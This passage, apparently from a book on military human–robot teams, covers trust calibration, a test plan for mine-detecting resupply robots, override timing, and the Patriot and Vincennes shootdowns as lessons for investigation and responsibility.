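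In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox found that such messages affected military and civilian participants differently, so a message that suits civilians may not suit soldiers.

A deeper problem with an apology is that it doesn't change the detector. If the soldier's trust recovers, he will overtrust the detector as much as he did before the mine went off. An explanation is better when it gives him information he can use, such as that the detector misses mines under wet leaves. A demonstrated repair is best. Engineers fix the fault, lay dummy mines under wet leaves on similar ground, and let the soldier count how many the robot finds. His trust then rises only as far as the count justifies.

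Units in the field often can't repair anything before dark, so the most useful idea for them is Webb and Hunt's proposal to aim for sufficient trust instead of restored trust. Webb and Hunt argue that the trust a task needs changes with the situation. If a soldier's trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or it can lower the amount needed by giving him more control.

On the track, the soldier could send the drone over the remaining leaves, have a scout walk the worst stretch and steer the second robot along the searched line himself. The ammunition would then arrive without anyone having to trust the detector again. This requires attention, which he may not have to spare with three robots moving, and a working radio link.

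The rest of Webb and Hunt's framework is much less developed. They imagine robots that estimate their teammates' trust during a mission and act to adjust it, but their direct evidence comes mainly from the experiment with 22 people. A robot designed to raise a soldier's trust could succeed without becoming more reliable. The framework also includes warning people who trust a machine too much, which would be safer to build first.

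### A test plan for the resupply team

The plan below tests the robots, the soldier and the whole team. Its figures are illustrative, and a real unit would set its own before seeing any results. Someone outside both the platoon and the manufacturer should run the tests.

| Test | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The lead robot passes 120 dummy mines on dry ground and 120 under wet leaves, with no human help | Finds at least 104 on each kind of ground |
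| Forecast | Before each set, the soldier writes down how many it will find | Within 12 of the count both times |
| Route proposals | In the simulator, the planner proposes 20 routes, ten of them flawed | Soldier rejects at least nine flawed routes and accepts at least eight sound ones |
| Planted failures | Ten failures at unannounced moments over six full runs | Soldier notices at least nine within a minute, including every one that could hurt somebody |
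| Stopping for people | A dummy figure moves into a robot's path 300 times | The robot stops every time |
| Delivery | The same six runs, two of them under jamming | Ammunition arrives before dark on at least five |

The test uses 120 mines so that it can distinguish a good detector from a poor one. With a pass mark of 104, a detector with a true detection rate of 80 per cent would pass by luck about four times in 100, and one with a rate of 90 per cent would fail about one time in ten. With only 60 mines and a pass mark of 54, the poor detector would pass about as rarely, but the good one would fail four times in ten.

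Stopping for people needs more trials because a single failure is so serious. A robot that fails one time in 100 would still have about a one-in-20 chance of stopping correctly 300 times in a row.

The forecast measures whether the soldier's trust is calibrated. If the detector finds 60 per cent of the mines under leaves, he should expect it to find about 72 of 120. A soldier who forecasts 108 on both kinds of ground has failed, even if he has driven robots for a year. The route test measures how often he accepts flawed routes and how often he rejects sound ones. A soldier who accepts every route scores ten on the sound ones and zero on the flawed ones, and one who rejects every route gets the reverse scores.

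All crew members fill in TOAST separately after the first and last runs, before the review. The assessor compares their answers with what the crew did during the runs. Crew members also rate their workload. If a robot breaks down, the run counts as a failure, the crew answers the questionnaire at once, and a spare takes over.

The platoon can still use the robots after some failed tests. If the detector fails under leaves but the soldier predicted this, the platoon leader can approve the robots for dry ground and require a drone and a scout when leaves cover the track. If the detector passes but the soldier's forecast is wrong, the soldier goes back to the practice lane. If a robot fails to stop for the dummy even once, neither robot moves near people until engineers have found the cause and the robots have passed all 300 trials again.

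The unit repeats the detector and forecast tests after every software update. It repeats the planted-failure test every three months, with different failures each time, so that soldiers learn how the robot behaves instead of memorising the test.

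## When to override a robot, and how to investigate a failure

A soldier overrides a robot when he halts it, reroutes it, takes the controls or cancels an action it is about to take. He can do this only if he learns about the problem in time to act, and he often has only seconds.

### Twelve seconds

Suppose a robot moving at 5 m/s, three times as fast as the resupply robots, detects a hazard 60 m ahead, which it will reach in 12 seconds. The radio link takes 1 second, and the soldier needs 3 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to work out what is wrong and 1 to act. If he is busy with a second robot, he takes 6 seconds longer to notice the alert. All the figures are illustrative.

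```
time available    60 m / 5 m/s           = 12 s
one robot         1 + 3 + 5 + 1          = 10 s   2 s to spare
two robots        1 + (3 + 6) + 5 + 1    = 16 s   4 s too late
halt first        1 + (3 + 6) + 1        = 11 s   1 s to spare
```

In the last line, the soldier halts the robot before he knows what is wrong, much as the fire officer ordered his crew out of the burning house. Skipping the 5 seconds of diagnosis brings him back within the limit, but leaves only 1 second, which is barely enough for the robot to brake. Slowing the robot helps more, because at 3.75 m/s it would take 16 seconds to reach the hazard, and even the busy soldier could diagnose the problem before acting.

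When a resupply robot moving at full speed detects a suspicious patch, the soldier has less than 4 seconds before it must stop, but he needs 10. The robot therefore has to stop by itself, and the soldier then decides whether it continues.

To override a robot effectively, a soldier needs both time to act and information showing that he should. If the detector scores a mine hidden under leaves at 0.4 and the robot stops only at 0.7 or higher, the robot will keep going. The soldier may have had an hour to halt it but no reason to do so.

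A soldier needs less evidence to stop a robot than to make it continue. A needless halt usually loses a few minutes, so he can stop the robot on a hunch. Before he overrides its alarm and sends it on, he should have a second source, such as a new picture from the drone. This rule applies only when stopping is safe. A robot halted in the open may attract drones, and an air-defence crew that holds its fire may be hit.

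### The Tornado

There is little public evidence of how ground robots fail their own crews. Ukraine's monthly totals leave out failed missions, and the breakdowns in the US Army's live-fire trial happened in training. Highly automated air-defence systems have a longer accident record, which official inquiries have examined in detail.

A Patriot battery is a US Army unit with a radar, a control station and launchers for shooting down missiles and aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, and both crew members died. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

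The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an answer to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

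The Tornado's IFF equipment should have prevented this. The ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But it had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have shown. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

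The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, describes the second accident, which followed an attempt to give people more control. After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready.

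Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order caused a launcher to fire at the false track. The interceptor, which has its own seeker, instead found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

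The standby setting was meant to keep a person in charge of firing, but it worked only if that person remembered which mode the batteries were in. The tactical director either didn't know or forgot under pressure. A soldier on the track can likewise give an order he didn't intend if he presses "resume" to clear an alert and this also authorises the robot to cross the suspicious patch.

Hawley traces both accidents to the way the Army adopted the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely. Its automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. Hawley described the risks in a 1992 paper, but the Army later reduced its crews' experience and training.

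His warnings had gone unheeded, which gave him some reason to stress them, but the Defense Science Board (2005) independently reached a similar conclusion. It found that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 war, in which Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

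An apparently reliable system can fail badly. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, so they almost always left friendly aircraft alone. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five destroyed a friendly aircraft. The same effect made most of the mine detector's alarms false.

The remedy is less clear. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within a minute. He describes an automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automated in practice. He also reports similar errors in later tests when events departed from the script.

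Too much human control also has risks. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came. Before that, according to the Defense Science Board, the batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

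### The airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar with computers, displays and missiles. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

The official investigation doesn't support that description. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who points out that the ship's Aegis system could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. But its data were accurate. The ship's tapes show an aircraft that climbed steadily and sent only the IFF code that airliners use. Iranian military aircraft sometimes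 used that code too, so it didn't prove the aircraft was an airliner.

The identification came from the crew. An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". Another operator, using a separate IFF device, then saw a military code and announced an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to the same airfield. He had set the device's range to the area of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the aircraft he had selected, so the device may have picked up a military aircraft there.

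In the last minutes, several crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. They put it at about 7,800 feet and 445 knots, but the tapes show it above 12,000 feet, still climbing, at about 380 knots. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, accepted a medical team's suggestion that stress and fatigue had led the main crew member making these reports to see what he expected to see.

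*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, offers another explanation. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about 4474, he received a correct report about the Navy jet, not the airliner.

The 1988 findings give this some support, recording that about two minutes before the launch an operator briefly called up track 4474, then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. That is almost exactly the speed the crew reported for the airliner. The match is circumstantial, and stress may also have kept anyone from noticing the mix-up. But if Cox is right, a design fault in the track numbering was a major cause of the error.

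Rogers was fighting small Iranian boats and relied on his air-defence officer. That officer relied on the shouted reports, although the console in front of him showed the altitude rising. The officer testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and that the data meant nothing to him. Rogers learned of a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and the decision itself took less than a minute. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

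The importance of the false altitude is disputed. Crist thought that the last report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft had taken off from an airfield the military also used, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. He also argued that the crew would still have treated the aircraft as a possible enemy without the F-14 label.

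David Carlson, captain of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and showed no sign of a fighter's radar, and he correctly judged that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't say so because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

### Why a human in the loop prevented none of these accidents

The Patriot crews acted on a machine's output when it was wrong. The Vincennes crew had correct data but acted on something else. The officers who made the decision didn't exactly reject the data, since they never compared it with the reports. Carlson made a different mistake when he gave up a correct judgement because he expected a machine to be more accurate.

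In each case, a person acted before the missile launched. The Patriot crew in Kuwait launched at the Tornado, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, and Rogers turned the firing key. Their involvement added little protection because they lacked the information or understanding they needed to disagree with the machine. The Patriot crew had no independent view of the aircraft, and the tactical director misjudged what his order would do. The correct altitude was available on Rogers's ship, but he did not have it in front of him.

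Telling crews to trust machines less would have helped in Kuwait but might have done harm on the Vincennes. A crew needs to know which of its sources are independent. Four men who report a descending aircraft may all be repeating one man's mistake, just as ten robots with the same detector would all miss the same mine. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the Army psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. These crews followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists did, and they talked to each other less before deciding. The experiments didn't involve combat, but they suggest automation can also weaken the checks crew members make on each other.

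Display design matters as well. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which reported leaked findings from the Vincennes investigation, blamed overwrought sailors who misread their data. But the ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so Rogers would have had to look for it elsewhere. Crowe recommended that the Navy examine ways to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and redesign the displays to separate crucial information from the rest.

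The platoon should test each override before the run. The platoon leader should be able to say who can use it, how many seconds that person will have to act, and what information they will have that doesn't come from the robot. Nobody can use an override when the radio link is down, so the robot's rule for a lost link has to be safe without human help.

### Questions for an investigator

Suppose the lead robot has driven over the mine under the wet leaves. The table lists what an investigator should ask and collect, with findings invented for illustration.

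| Question | What to collect | Finding on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Were conditions outside the tested range? | Test reports, software version, weather, the robot's pictures | Engineers had tested the detector only on dry ground |
| What could the soldier see? | A recording of his screen as well as the sensor data | Nothing unusual, because a score of 0.4 sent him no picture |
| How much time did he have? | A log with times, from the first detection to the loss | Six seconds, but no alert told him to use them |
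| What had training taught him? | Training records, and interviews with him and others in the unit | He had practised only on a dry lane, where the detector found nine mines in ten |
| Who set the threshold? | The settings file, and the names of those who chose and approved it | An engineer chose 0.7, and the platoon leader never saw the count of missed mines |

Together, the answers explain the loss far better than "operator error" does. The soldier could not reasonably have decided differently, and a replacement looking at the same screen would also have lost the robot.

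The investigator has to secure the records quickly. The Navy sent the Vincennes's data tapes by courier to a laboratory within days, and they showed that the crew's memories differed from what the radar had recorded. But the tapes held no data from the display system, so nobody could establish what the captain and his air-defence officer had called up on their consoles. A robot's log should therefore store what the soldier's screen showed and which buttons he pressed. Without that record, an investigator may have to guess what the soldier knew, even with the detector's exact scores.

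The log should also record the robot's mode and what each command did in that mode. In the F/A-18's case, recording only the order would make it look like a decision to fire.

An investigator who knows the outcome will find warning signs that were much harder to notice at the time. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do. Investigators can test such a judgement by replaying the same screen, at the same speed, to other trained soldiers who don't know how the event ended. If most of them make the same choice, the cause is probably the screen, the training or the time allowed.

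The inquiry should also cover events well before the last minute. According to Cox, the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters in pursuit of the boats, against standing orders. The Navy left this out of the public version of its report, and Crowe told the press that the ship had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. Some naval officers thought that Rogers had so little time because of his own aggressive actions. Likewise, a platoon leader who sends three robots out on the track at full speed, an hour before dark, leaves the soldier less time.

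For the same reason, the investigator should not belong to the platoon or work for the manufacturer. The British board examined the Tornado's IFF fault as closely as it did the American battery, and it recommended changes on both sides.

The same questions are worth asking after a near miss. Hawley reports anecdotes of several close calls between Patriot crews and friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, and says that later tests produced some of the same kinds of incident that occurred in 2003. A platoon that records each time a robot stops too late, takes the wrong track or fails to arrive can find a pattern before anyone is killed.

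### Who is responsible

People can easily shift blame onto a machine. In another article for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, an Army project officer for AI, recalls a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger at a tournament. An organiser told reporters that the operators must have overlooked some flaws and added, "We have nothing to do with the robot."

Hay describes a similar incentive for commanders. One who follows his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the software can argue that he used the most advanced tool available. An inquiry should therefore ask in both cases whether the decision was reasonable given the time and information the person had.

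The soldier who operates the robot should answer for what he did with the time, information and training he had. He is at least partly responsible for the loss if he pressed "drive over" without looking at the picture, or switched off an alarm because it annoyed him, but not if the screen showed no sign of the danger. Someone still has to correct whatever led him into the mistake.

The commander is responsible for choosing to use the robot in those conditions, for the number of robots each soldier supervises, for the robots' speed and for the thresholds he accepted. He can't pass this responsibility to the soldier in charge of the robot if he gave that soldier 4 seconds to do a job that takes 10. Senior commanders are responsible for training and doctrine. The British inquiry listed the Patriot's firing doctrine, crew training, rules of engagement and airspace planning among the causes of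 the Tornado's loss, and the crew in Kuwait controlled none of these.

The developer is responsible for defects and for limits that the unit could not have known about. These include the Patriot's over-broad criteria, unless the Army asked for them, and the Tornado's IFF equipment, which could fail without a warning in the cockpit. After the accident, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended changing the equipment so that the warning appeared in all failure modes. If a manufacturer has tested its mine-detecting robot only on dry ground, it has to say so clearly. Once it has, a platoon leader who sends the robot over wet leaves accepts that risk.

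These shares don't have to add up to a fixed total, and one person's failure doesn't excuse another's. Under pressure, though, institutions sometimes conclude that nobody was at fault. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. Crist sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure for passing on unchecked information, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Whatever their merits, these decisions left no one in the Navy formally responsible for a mistake that killed 290 people.

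Whether anyone is liable in court depends on national law and the facts of the case, but the unit can settle who answers for each decision before the resupply run. The platoon leader can write down the threshold, the speed, the number of robots, the ground the tests covered and the rule for a lost link, with the name of the person who approved each one. If the lead robot is lost, the investigator can then start with those names instead of only the soldier who was holding the controller.
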